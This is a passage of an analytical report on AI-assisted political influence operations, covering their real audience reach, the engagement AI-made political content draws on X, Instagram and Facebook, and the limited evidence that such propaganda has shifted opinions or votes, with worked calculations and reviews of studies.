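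Prior agreement is the explanation with the most support in the polling. Republicans and Democrats watched the same three Trump videos and reacted very differently. The Lego videos attacked a war that was already unpopular, and IranWire describes them as recirculating existing divisions in American society. Word In Black (2026) quotes one American viewer who felt "conflicted" about enjoying obvious propaganda that expressed their own feelings about the Trump administration. If agreement is what attracts viewers, even a huge audience includes few people to persuade, though the videos might still move some viewers to act on views they already hold.

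A familiar form makes foreign material easier to follow. Explosive Media's spokesman told the BBC that the studio uses Lego-style graphics because they are "a world language". An analyst told RFE/RL that Iran had long used AI in foreign influence operations without much success, but is doing better now that it uses hip-hop and Lego. The White House also borrowed from famous games, films and cartoons, but still drew objections. 404 Media suggests that the White House's game jokes required more inside knowledge than Lego does.

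These hypotheses also share a selection bias, because they come from cases famous enough for people to study. Other groups have surely made funny, familiar, openly artificial videos that hardly anyone watched, and without counting those failures, researchers cannot tell how much the four conditions improve a video's chances of winning an audience.

An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could show one group a Lego-style video, a second group a human presenter reading the same script, a third a realistic AI video making the same claims and a fourth nothing. Asking everyone afterwards about the war and the Iranian government would show whether each video changed opinions of the war, the government or both. Letting people skip the video whenever they liked would show which version keeps them watching.

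## How many real people do AI-assisted influence operations reach?

Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that investigators have exposed reached few real people, even when they published a lot. Explosive Media, whose Lego-style videos drew tens of millions of views, is the main exception. Other operations that found an audience usually used an existing one, such as a radio station's listeners or a popular account's followers. But the known cases are a skewed sample, and investigators seldom know how many people each operation reached.

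### Who saw Russian accounts in 2016

The most careful measurement of an influence operation's audience covers a campaign from before generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users conducted in April 2016, again just before that year's presidential election, and after it. They also collected posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own list to identify those from the Internet Research Agency.

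At least one Russian post appeared in the feeds of 63% of respondents. About 51 million American adults used Twitter at the time, so the potential audience was

0.63 × 51 million ≈ 32 million people.

However, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

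One per cent of the sample is about 15 people. If exposure was as concentrated in the last month as over the whole campaign, each of them had about

0.70 × 4 ÷ 0.01 = 280

Russian posts a day in their feed. The 90% of respondents with the least exposure had an average of one post every 11 days.

People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them probably supported Donald Trump already. Few people followed the Russian accounts directly. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts. Only 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds, so the other 99% added very little to the campaign's reach. Generative AI makes it cheaper to run accounts like that 99%.

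Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's views on eight election issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. A large swing is therefore unlikely, but the interval includes shifts that could matter in a very close state.

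Nobody randomised who saw the posts, and the researchers knew what was in people's feeds but not what they read. The estimates also depend heavily on the few people with the most exposure, so they are weak evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided voters. The study covered only Twitter. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

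### The cases AI companies have reported

Most of the evidence on the reach of AI-assisted operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), covered five operations and placed none of them above Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale.

The ratings in OpenAI's 2026 reports vary more. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs and technology policy. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the Russian-run research institute that borrowed real experts' names. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers three further cases in the table, from Argentina, Africa and a Russian network called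 Rybar.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that the company calls Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, and it was the first at that level that the company had disrupted. The table also includes six of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026.

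| Actor | Output | Distribution | Observed audience | Breakout rating and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns | Short comments and cartoons | Fake accounts, mainly on X | Little or no engagement | One, OpenAI |
| Kenyan marketer | Political tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | No real audience found | One, Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Little engagement | Two, Anthropic |
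| Turkish technology company, in Malaysia | Rewritten news and false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Only the operators' own unverified figures | Two, Anthropic |
| Iranian exile opposition group | Articles, posts and AI-made spokespeople | Its own broadcast and social media outlets | Unconfirmed | Two, Anthropic |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Video channels on three platforms | No sign of a wider audience | Three, Anthropic |
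| Russian-run research institute | Promotional posts | Social media and Telegram | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low Three, OpenAI |
| Russian Rybar network | Posts in several languages | Established X and Telegram accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High Three, OpenAI |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Facebook pages and regional news sites | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts | Low Four, OpenAI |
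| Russian-origin operation in Africa | Long articles by an invented academic | Facebook pages and African news sites | About 3,000 followers on its largest known page | Low Four, OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Daily broadcasts, but no listener count | Four, Anthropic |
| Russian operation Dark Clark | Internal reports and fake leaked documents | A front research centre in Latin America | News outlets picked up false stories, by the operatives' account | Five, Bot Mutiny |

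### Volume without an audience

The French agency, LKM Company, published the most articles of any operation in the table. It used Claude to write original stories for invented local newspapers and to rewrite real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. Anthropic thinks the agency worked for paying clients, possibly including some with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. AI raised its output, as it did for DCWeekly, but the articles drew little observable response. Fake personas linked to Congo made up much of its X accounts' early following.

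The Kenyan operator had Claude turn talking points into sets of 50 tweets. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others promoted retail brands. Anthropic found no sign that the political tweets reached real people.

Even a large operation can reach few people. In 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that autumn. The user's reports referred to a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. When OpenAI searched for the campaign's material, it found YouTube videos with no more than four views each. The campaign's most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign, and the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The search probably missed much of the material, because platforms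 had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the user's count.

Investigators outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the social media analysis firm Graphika, reviewed nine operations linked to Russia, China and pro-India interests. AI had helped them produce more content faster, but much of it was slop, with stiff video presenters, garbled text and poor grammar, and few real users engaged with it.

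One of the nine, a pro-China network called Shadow Play, is harder to dismiss. It had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers on at least 30 YouTube channels by 2023, and its channels gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. If both totals cover roughly the same videos, the average was

120 million ÷ 4,500 ≈ 27,000 views per video.

Some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that the network failed to attract organic engagement. But many people watch YouTube without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't show whether the network had a large, passive audience or many artificial views.

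Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. VIGINUM's report is about Storm-1516, the campaign that spread the false stories about Zelenskyy's purchases.

Both judgments can be right, because a story may attract nobody to the site where it first appears and still spread widely once other people repeat it. According to Jackson and Hendrix, the Clemson researchers followed Storm-1516's stories beyond social media into Google searches. People who search for a story have at least heard of it, though they may be trying to check it, and counting likes on the operation's own posts would miss them.

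### Borrowed audiences

A batch of tweets from the Rybar network is the clearest evidence that distribution matters. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

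This is close to an experiment, since the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time for the same purpose. However, there were only six tweets, each worded differently. The comparison shows that an AI-written tweet can spread widely, but not whether human-written tweets would have done better, because AI wrote all six.

Other operations relied on news sites for an audience. The campaign in Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. It ran Facebook pages that posed as news outlets, but these typically had only a few hundred followers. The operation in Africa published commentary by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who seems not to exist but whose name appeared on 53 articles online. Both did poorly on social media, and OpenAI put them in the low end of Category Four only because real news sites had published some of their articles.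 OpenAI reports no readership figures for those articles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Iranian operatives who invented reporters also got articles published.

In the Central African Republic, the operation had its own radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, later used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts that sounded like a local journalist's. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material.

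Anthropic found the widest real reach in cases like this one, where state media distributed the material. It also banned four people who had used Claude to produce material for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik and RT. Some of their text aired, and one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

AI should not be credited with these audiences. Radio Lengo Songo was broadcasting years before Claude was available, and Sputnik and RT are older still. AI let their staff produce more, but there is no evidence that it brought them more listeners. The radio operation's Category Four rating is based on where the material appeared, because Anthropic had no count of listeners.

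The People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian exile group, had satellite television and shortwave radio, but Anthropic rated its operation only Category Two because the material stayed within the group's own outlets and the accounts that amplified them.

Dark Clark received the highest rating, but AI seems to have written little of what it published. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited people in Latin America to work for a supposed research centre, apparently without telling them that Russians ran it. Their real research made up much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and also to help create fake leaked documents. The claims of success in those reports need outside confirmation.

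The reported cases suggest that access to an audience limits an operation more than the cost of writing does. They can't prove it, because operations with access to broadcasters or newspapers often differ in other ways and may have more money, experienced staff or better knowledge of the country. A fair test would send the same material through established and new outlets chosen at random, and the Rybar tweets come closest to that.

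### What a Category Three rating can hide

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used Claude to invent news in Bengali that supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator used a custom program to request headlines, stories and image prompts in fixed batches. The operator planned to use the results in livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

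Anthropic found videos matching this material on several channels and accounts across the three platforms, but found no evidence that the material had reached an audience outside those accounts. It rated the operation Category Three.

These two findings are compatible because the Breakout Scale is based on the number of platforms and communities an operation reaches, not the number of viewers. An operation with ten channels serving different communities on three platforms would be in Category Three even if each channel had 50 viewers, or at most 500 people in total. If 100,000 members of a single Facebook community watched one video, the operation would be in Category One.

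OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to apply Category Three differently. For the Russian-run research institute, OpenAI described the category as involving "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Anthropic based its rating of the Bangladeshi operation on the number of platforms, channels and accounts. But it put the Malaysian operation, which also used several platforms, in Category Two because it saw no breakout into authentic communities. The Bangladeshi operation arguably belonged in Category Two as well, unless independent people ran some of its channels.

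As a result, Category Three covers very different audiences. Rybar's main Telegram channel alone has about 1.4 million subscribers. Nobody knows how many people watched the Bangladeshi videos, though the number could be large. Anthropic could not trace all the channels that carried the material, and it has no access to viewing figures for Facebook livestreams.

### Which operations are missing

Threat reports probably understate the size of audiences, partly because AI companies have to search for the published version of what an operator generated. They may never find it if someone has rewritten the text or read it aloud in a video.

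Early bans have a similar effect. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency before its network could build a real audience. The agency registered its sites in mid-2025, and the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least three months to attract readers. This suggests that publishing thousands of articles doesn't attract readers quickly, though the articles might have done so eventually.

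Anthropic prefers to publish notable cases, which may make audiences look larger than they are, because the operations it leaves out were probably less successful on average. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scams and hacking, by October 2025. A count of published cases can't show what share of all influence operations found an audience.

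Operations that run on other models may not appear in these reports. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement referred to Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the organisation's own machines. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user asked ChatGPT first to help plan it and later to polish a status report.

Investigators are also more likely to catch careless operators. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that the networks behind much AI slop are easy to recognise as fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 80 careless operations and 20 careful ones, and that investigators find half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones. They would know of 40 careless operations and 2 careful ones. Careful operations would be 20% of the total but only

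2 ÷ (40 + 2) ≈ 5%

of the known cases. Investigators would then be right that the operations they had found were mostly slop, but wrong to assume the same of the rest.

Commercial interests could influence the ratings too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that the operators misused, so they benefit from showing that they stopped the abuse before it did much harm. Graphika sells monitoring services, so it has more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down. Its finding of limited reach is therefore useful support for the two companies' ratings.

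An undiscovered operation with a mass audience is possible but not very likely, since journalists and researchers tend to notice material that millions of people see. Operations aimed at small groups are much easier to miss. In the case of the Iranian exile group, Anthropic found operators had used Claude to pose as a real activist and talk about politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent a made-up news story to more than 30 contacts at once. That is a tiny audience, but people have more reason to believe a message from someone they know than a post from a stranger.

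## Does AI-generated political content draw more engagement than other content?

Whether AI-generated political content draws more engagement depends on what researchers compare it with. Among posts that X users had flagged as misleading, AI-made posts got more likes and reposts than the others. But among all images about an election, AI-made images got far fewer views on X and fewer likes on Instagram than other images. These studies compare posts on the same platform regardless of who made them, so they are not limited to covert operations.

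### Facebook pages that grew on AI images

Early evidence suggested that AI images were an easy way to build an audience. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The images showed log cabins, children with wood carvings and, in one case, Jesus as a crab. Most of the pages seemed to be run for money or followers rather than political influence. One image of a kitchen was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions.

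Many commenters seemed not to notice that the pictures were AI-generated. Some congratulated a child on a painting when both the child and the painting were AI-generated. Others posted warnings. But comments are a poor guide to what most viewers believed, because people who recognise a fake may scroll past it, and some commenters appeared to be fake profiles run by scammers.

Facebook's recommendations probably helped. Posts from pages that users didn't follow rose from 8% of what people saw in their feeds in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Follower counts are less reliable evidence of an audience, since some operators pad their pages with fake followers. A page stolen from a touring band went from about 9,400 followers to some 300,000 more in the week after its new operators renamed it "Life Nature", and DiResta and Goldstein found such jumps suspicious.

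The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI images did better than photographs would have. DiResta and Goldstein also found some of the pages through Facebook's recommendations, so they were unlikely to come across pages nobody looked at. They warn that their sample isn't representative.

### Average and typical posts

Even with a comparison group, a few viral posts can greatly raise an average, for example when someone compares ten AI posts with ten others.

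| | AI posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Nine posts with 0, one with 2,000 | Ten posts with 50 each |
| Average | 200 | 50 |
| Median (the middle of the range) | 0 | 50 |

AI posts averaged four times as much engagement as other posts, but the median AI post got none. The average matters more to an operator who publishes thousands of posts and needs only one hit, while the median better predicts how any single post will do.

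Real engagement is also very uneven. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 139 leading Instagram accounts that posted about the 2024 US election. Memes from these accounts averaged 11,653 likes, but the median was 426.

The study's full sample contained 239,526 images from April to August 2024. An OpenAI detection tool identified the AI images, and a language model identified the memes, about 85% of which contained no AI imagery. With follower count held constant, AI images got fewer likes and comments than other images, while memes got more. AI-made memes did better than those two effects would predict. The meme format therefore seems to matter more than the use of AI.

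Chang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of likes, which shrinks the influence of very popular posts. On that scale, a post with 2,000 likes counts for less than twice as much as one with 50:

ln(2,001) ÷ ln(51) ≈ 7.6 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 1.9.

In this kind of analysis, the invented AI posts in the table would do much worse than the others, despite their higher average. The Instagram result therefore mainly describes typical posts, and a few AI images could still have drawn enormous engagement.

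### Flagged posts on X

The best-known finding that AI content draws more engagement is about averages, and it comes from *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025). The paper covers 82,076 posts that X users flagged as misleading through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Users write these corrections, and X displays one once people with differing views have rated it helpful. A language model read the notes and classed 7.3% of the posts as AI-made because they were described in a note as AI-made.

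| | AI-made | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes | 14,320 | 9,688 |
| Average reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 |
| Average followers of the account | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |

The AI posts got 48% more likes and 17% more reposts on average. But they were more likely to include a picture or video and to be about entertainment, and both may attract likes no matter who made the post. When Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for content and account differences, the advantage fell to 19% for likes and stayed at about 16% for reposts.

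A language model, not readers, rated how believable the posts were, and the researchers had told it that all of them were misleading. Human coders agreed with the model in 83% of the comparisons they checked. The ratings may still make AI fakes look less convincing than they are, because a post counted as AI-made only if someone had noticed and said so in a note. The most convincing fakes may therefore be missing from the data or counted among the non-AI posts.

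A larger problem is that posts with few views rarely get flagged. The average post in this sample had about 2 million views. If the ten invented AI posts had been on X, only the one with 2,000 likes would probably have received a note, and the other nine would have been missing from the data. The study therefore shows that AI posts did somewhat better among misleading posts that had already spread. It doesn't show that using AI makes a post more likely to spread, and it doesn't compare AI posts with truthful ones.

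Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found a similar advantage in a newer sample that runs to January 2026. It contains more than 150,000 entries about misleading images and videos, including some whose notes X never displayed. The researchers called a post viral if its total likes, reposts and replies were in the top 1% for that month. AI's share of viral image posts was 1.56 times its share of all image posts, and for video the ratio was 1.25. The top 1% is only about 20 image entries a month, so the monthly figures vary widely, but AI was over-represented in most months. This sample also leaves out posts that nobody flagged.

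### The 2025 Canadian election

Researchers can avoid that problem by collecting posts directly. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025. The vote was on April 28. They searched for terms such as the party leaders' names and, on X, left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They then used a detector they had trained on more than 5 million images to classify each picture as AI-made or not. They call all the AI images it found "deepfakes", including cartoons and art.

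The detector flagged 5.9% of the images: 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit (from only 1,440 posts) and 2.2% on Bluesky. A second model sorted the flagged images by their apparent purpose. Of these, 49.4% were non-political or "benign", meaning political satire and symbolism. The rest were defamatory, conspiratorial or hateful images, propaganda for a party or leader, or realistic fabrications that resembled news photographs.

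The researchers compared views only on X, six months after the posts appeared. AI images accounted for 0.5% of views, and politically harmful ones for 0.1%. If these percentages cover the same posts as the 7.9%, the average AI image got about 6% as many views as the average image of any other kind:

(0.5 ÷ 7.9) ÷ (99.5 ÷ 92.1) ≈ 0.06.

A few viral photographs can't explain the whole gap, because AI images also did worse across the rest of the range. Likes and reposts showed a similar pattern.

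Benign and non-political AI images had slightly higher median views than the others, while defamatory and hateful ones did poorly. Realistic fabrications were less common and among the more harmful types, but they drew more views than any other political category except benign images. Livernoche and colleagues therefore worry more about a few convincing fakes than about a large number of AI images.

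The Canadian and Community Notes results can both be right because the studies made different comparisons. Livernoche's team compared AI images with all other election images, including ordinary news photographs, and counted images that drew little engagement. Drolsbach's team compared AI posts with other misleading posts that people were already seeing.

### What detectors miss

The Canadian detector correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of AI images in a test on pictures from the same platforms. Real images are so much more common that even a small error rate matters. If the test results hold for the whole sample and p is the true share of AI images, then

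0.779p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.059,

which gives p ≈ 6.6%. The overall estimate is therefore slightly too low, as the researchers say. But about one in eight of the flagged images would be real, and on Bluesky, where AI images were rarest, more than a third would be. These corrections are rough, since an error rate of 0.8% means only eight or nine mistakes among the 1,057 real images in the test.

The AI images that the detector missed may matter more, because they could be the most realistic, and realistic fabrications drew relatively many views. But they are unlikely to reverse the result. If the missed images on X got as many views as ordinary photographs, AI images would make up about 9% of posts but less than 3% of views.

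Detecting AI images is a bigger problem for the main study of the 2024 US election. In *Synthetic Politics*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify images in election posts on X and estimate that AI made about 12% of them. An earlier version of the study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), reports that GPT-4o did very well on 2,400 test images, but these came from sources such as AI art forums and a general collection of web pictures, not from the election posts.

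Detectors do worse on images from real disputes. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested six of them on about 21,700 images from flagged X posts, the most accurate, GPT-5-mini, recognised 55% of AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. A detector with that error rate would flag 15% of a collection that contained no AI images, which is more than the 12% in the US study. That study used a different model on images that may have been easier to classify, so its estimate could still be about right. Testing its detector on its own data would have made the estimate more convincing.

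Detectors also become outdated. Google's Gemma 3 recognised 82% of AI images posted in early 2023 but only 62% of those from late 2025. As image generators improve, studies that rely on an old detector will put more AI images in the comparison group, which would hide part of any difference in engagement.

### Who posts AI images

Differences between accounts can be mistaken for effects of AI. In Canada, most of the accounts that shared many AI images had modest followings. Livernoche and colleagues did not adjust views for follower count, so some of the gap in views probably reflects small followings rather than unappealing images.

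Adjusting for followers can also bias the comparison if the sample contains only flagged posts. Suppose nobody writes a note until a post has 100,000 views. An account with a million followers can reach that with an ordinary post, but an account with a thousand followers needs an extraordinary one. Among flagged posts, small accounts will then seem to do unusually well for their size. The flagged AI posts came from smaller accounts on average, so the adjusted figures from Drolsbach's team could exaggerate the AI posts' advantage. This bias wouldn't explain why AI posts also had more likes before the adjustment.

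Geise, Luther and colleagues found in *A new face of political advertising?* (2025) that the far-right party Alternative for Germany used AI images on Instagram much more than other parties did before the 2025 German election. Comparing engagement with German parties' AI and non-AI posts would therefore partly compare that party's followers with other parties' followers.

In the US study, about 10% of users shared 80% of the AI images. Chen and colleagues identified 128 "superspreaders", who had posted many AI images that other people retweeted. Of these, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and the rest had no clear affiliation. About 83% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. The superspreaders as a group also behaved more like automated accounts than other users who shared AI images did. Their high engagement doesn't show that AI images are effective,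 because the researchers selected them for being retweeted.

The same study also made a fairer comparison, between AI images and other images from the same superspreaders. The AI images drew more positive and less toxic replies. Differences between accounts can't explain this result, but people may choose AI for different subjects, such as flattering portraits of their own candidate. The result also concerns only the tone of the replies, not their number.

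Posts are also easier to compare within a single conversation. *@GrokSet* (2026) compared posts by Grok, the AI model that answers users on X, with human posts in the same thread. Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. This is weak evidence about images that people post as their own, because Grok was writing text and everyone could see that it was an AI.

### More likes than discussion

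In the X studies, AI content was better at collecting likes than at starting discussions. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images and videos drew more likes relative to replies and reposts than real footage with a false caption did. In the data from Drolsbach's team, AI content's unadjusted advantage was nearly three times as large for likes as for reposts. Likes were also about seven times as common as reposts in those data, so a virality measure that adds the two, like the one Chrysidis and colleagues used, mostly reflects likes. A repost is usually more useful to a propagandist than a like because it shows the message to the reposter's followers.

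Weener and Chang (2026), in *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, studied 62,321 posts about Taiwan's Bluebird protests, which began in May 2024 against a law expanding parliament's powers. Here, by contrast, photographs of people got the largest share of views and likes. Drawings and other non-photographic images, many of them AI-generated, did relatively better on reposts. Protesters shared images of blue birds and deer, whose Chinese names sounded like the name of the street where they gathered, while their opponents shared images of toads and goblins.

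The Taiwanese category included graphics made without AI, so the result may have little to do with AI. The images also served different purposes. People can repost a blue bird to show which side they are on, but they have less reason to repost a photograph already exposed as fake.

The findings on realism also seem to conflict. Less believable posts got more likes in the flagged sample, but in Canada, realistic fabrications drew more views than most other political AI images. Satire and non-political pictures did even better there. Light material that few people would take as fact may be more popular than convincing fakes or open attacks.

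## Has AI-generated propaganda changed public opinion or votes?

No published study appears to have shown that AI-generated propaganda changed an election result or measurably shifted national opinion. But most studies of real elections could not have detected a small effect, which is enough to decide a very close race.

### From an experiment to an electorate

A message can shift its readers' opinions by several points and still leave the electorate almost unchanged if few voters read it.

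| Step | Assumption | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Views | n/a | 1,000,000 views |
| Different people | Each person sees the post 2.5 times on average | 400,000 people |
| Can vote in this election | 25% | 100,000 |
| Pay attention to the post | 10% | 10,000 |
| Change their view | Persuasive effect of 5 points | 500 |
| Still hold the new view on election day | 50% | 250 |

At that rate, it takes 4,000 views to produce one lasting change of mind.

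The steps multiply, so doubling any of the percentages doubles the result, and the percentages that matter most are those that could be furthest from the truth. If the new view never faded, the result would only double. Greater attention could raise it the most, because the post would shift 2,500 people if all 100,000 voters paid attention to it. A weaker persuasive effect could lower it the most. Five points is plausible for a policy question, but field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in US general elections close to zero. With an effect that small, reaching a large audience would still change few votes.

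A captive audience changes the result a great deal. Suppose the same 400,000 people listen to the only radio station in their region, all of them can vote there, and half pay attention:

400,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5,000.

That is 20 times as many people as before. They would also hear fewer replies from the other side, so more of the effect might last.

How much this result matters depends on how close the race is. If all 250 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 500 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Keeping an opponent's supporter at home changes the margin by only one vote. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In a state with a margin of 100,000, the same post would not change the outcome.

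The figure of 250 is probably too high, because someone can believe an accusation and still vote for the accused, and many of the people who see a partisan post already agree with it. A hundred such posts would shift fewer than 25,000 people, since they would keep reaching the same heavy users. In the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016, 1% of people accounted for 70% of the exposures.

### What election assessments could have detected

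Assessments of the 2024 elections mostly found less deceptive AI material than people had feared. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Capital News Service (2026) that AI was not the main source of misinformation that year, and that most of it came from text-based claims because AI-generated content generally didn't look real enough. However, AI could have helped write some of those text-based claims without fact-checkers noticing.

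Fact-checkers in Taiwan and India had a similar impression of their own 2024 elections, and in Canada's 2025 election AI images drew about 0.5% of image views on X. These methods would have revealed a flood of convincing fakes, but they can't detect a change in votes because they only measure how much material there was or how many people saw it. They also miss most private messages, such as the AI-generated memes that friends forwarded to a trader in Jaipur, India (NPR, 2024).

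An election result doesn't show whether propaganda changed any votes. NPR also describes a video in which the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Indonesians soon elected Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, as president, but he might have won by the same margin without the video. Losing candidates can also wrongly attribute a result to propaganda, as a candidate for mayor in Louisiana may have done when he partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat.

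To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, and they would need a very large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in a roughly even race, each group would need about

2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people.

Here 0.25 is the variance of a vote that splits evenly, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance of detection at the 5% significance level. In the invented example, 250 switched votes among 100,000 exposed voters is an effect of 0.25 percentage points. Detecting it would take more than 600,000 people in each group, six times the number who saw the post. Researchers who know how people had planned to vote need fewer, but a survey of one or two thousand people would still miss an effect of this size.

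In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues conclude that manipulation with AI outside the laboratory is documented but not yet widespread. They find limited systematic evidence that it works better than human-made material. They rely partly on AI companies' investigations, which found little sign that people widely shared content from influence operations, and partly on an estimate that AI made only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. The share was 7.3% among misleading posts that X users flagged, so the 1% estimate depends heavily on the platform and on who does the flagging.

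Neither kind of evidence measures a change in opinion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ethical concerns make realistic tests difficult, since researchers can't send disinformation to randomly chosen voters before an election. They therefore conclude that nobody has shown a large effect, which doesn't rule one out.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI advertising in 2026 than in any earlier election. Trackers had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by September 4 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). Spending had reached $137 million by late October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*), and the post-election total was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan Media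 Project estimates that campaigns spent $50,000 on such ads in the 2024 elections.

Deck adds that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. A national swing towards or away from the party could therefore look like an effect of AI ads even if it had another cause. No post-election analysis appears to have estimated how many votes the ads changed.

#### What candidates posted

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, a study by University of Washington researchers, examined text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates in federal, state and local races. Its list covered 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, though not all had material online. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House.

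Hardly any candidates disclosed their AI use. The researchers checked 505 posts on X with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. They found one notice on campaign websites. State laws on deceptive AI content in elections had no overall association with how much AI candidates used, although candidates for federal office used slightly less AI when such a law applied. Most of these laws cover only deceptive material, so much of the undisclosed use was probably legal.

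The figure for images is shaky. The researchers tested their detector, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI-made. Real images that it mistook for AI made up 5.2% of the whole test, which is a much larger share of the real images:

0.052 × 340 ÷ 170 ≈ 10%.

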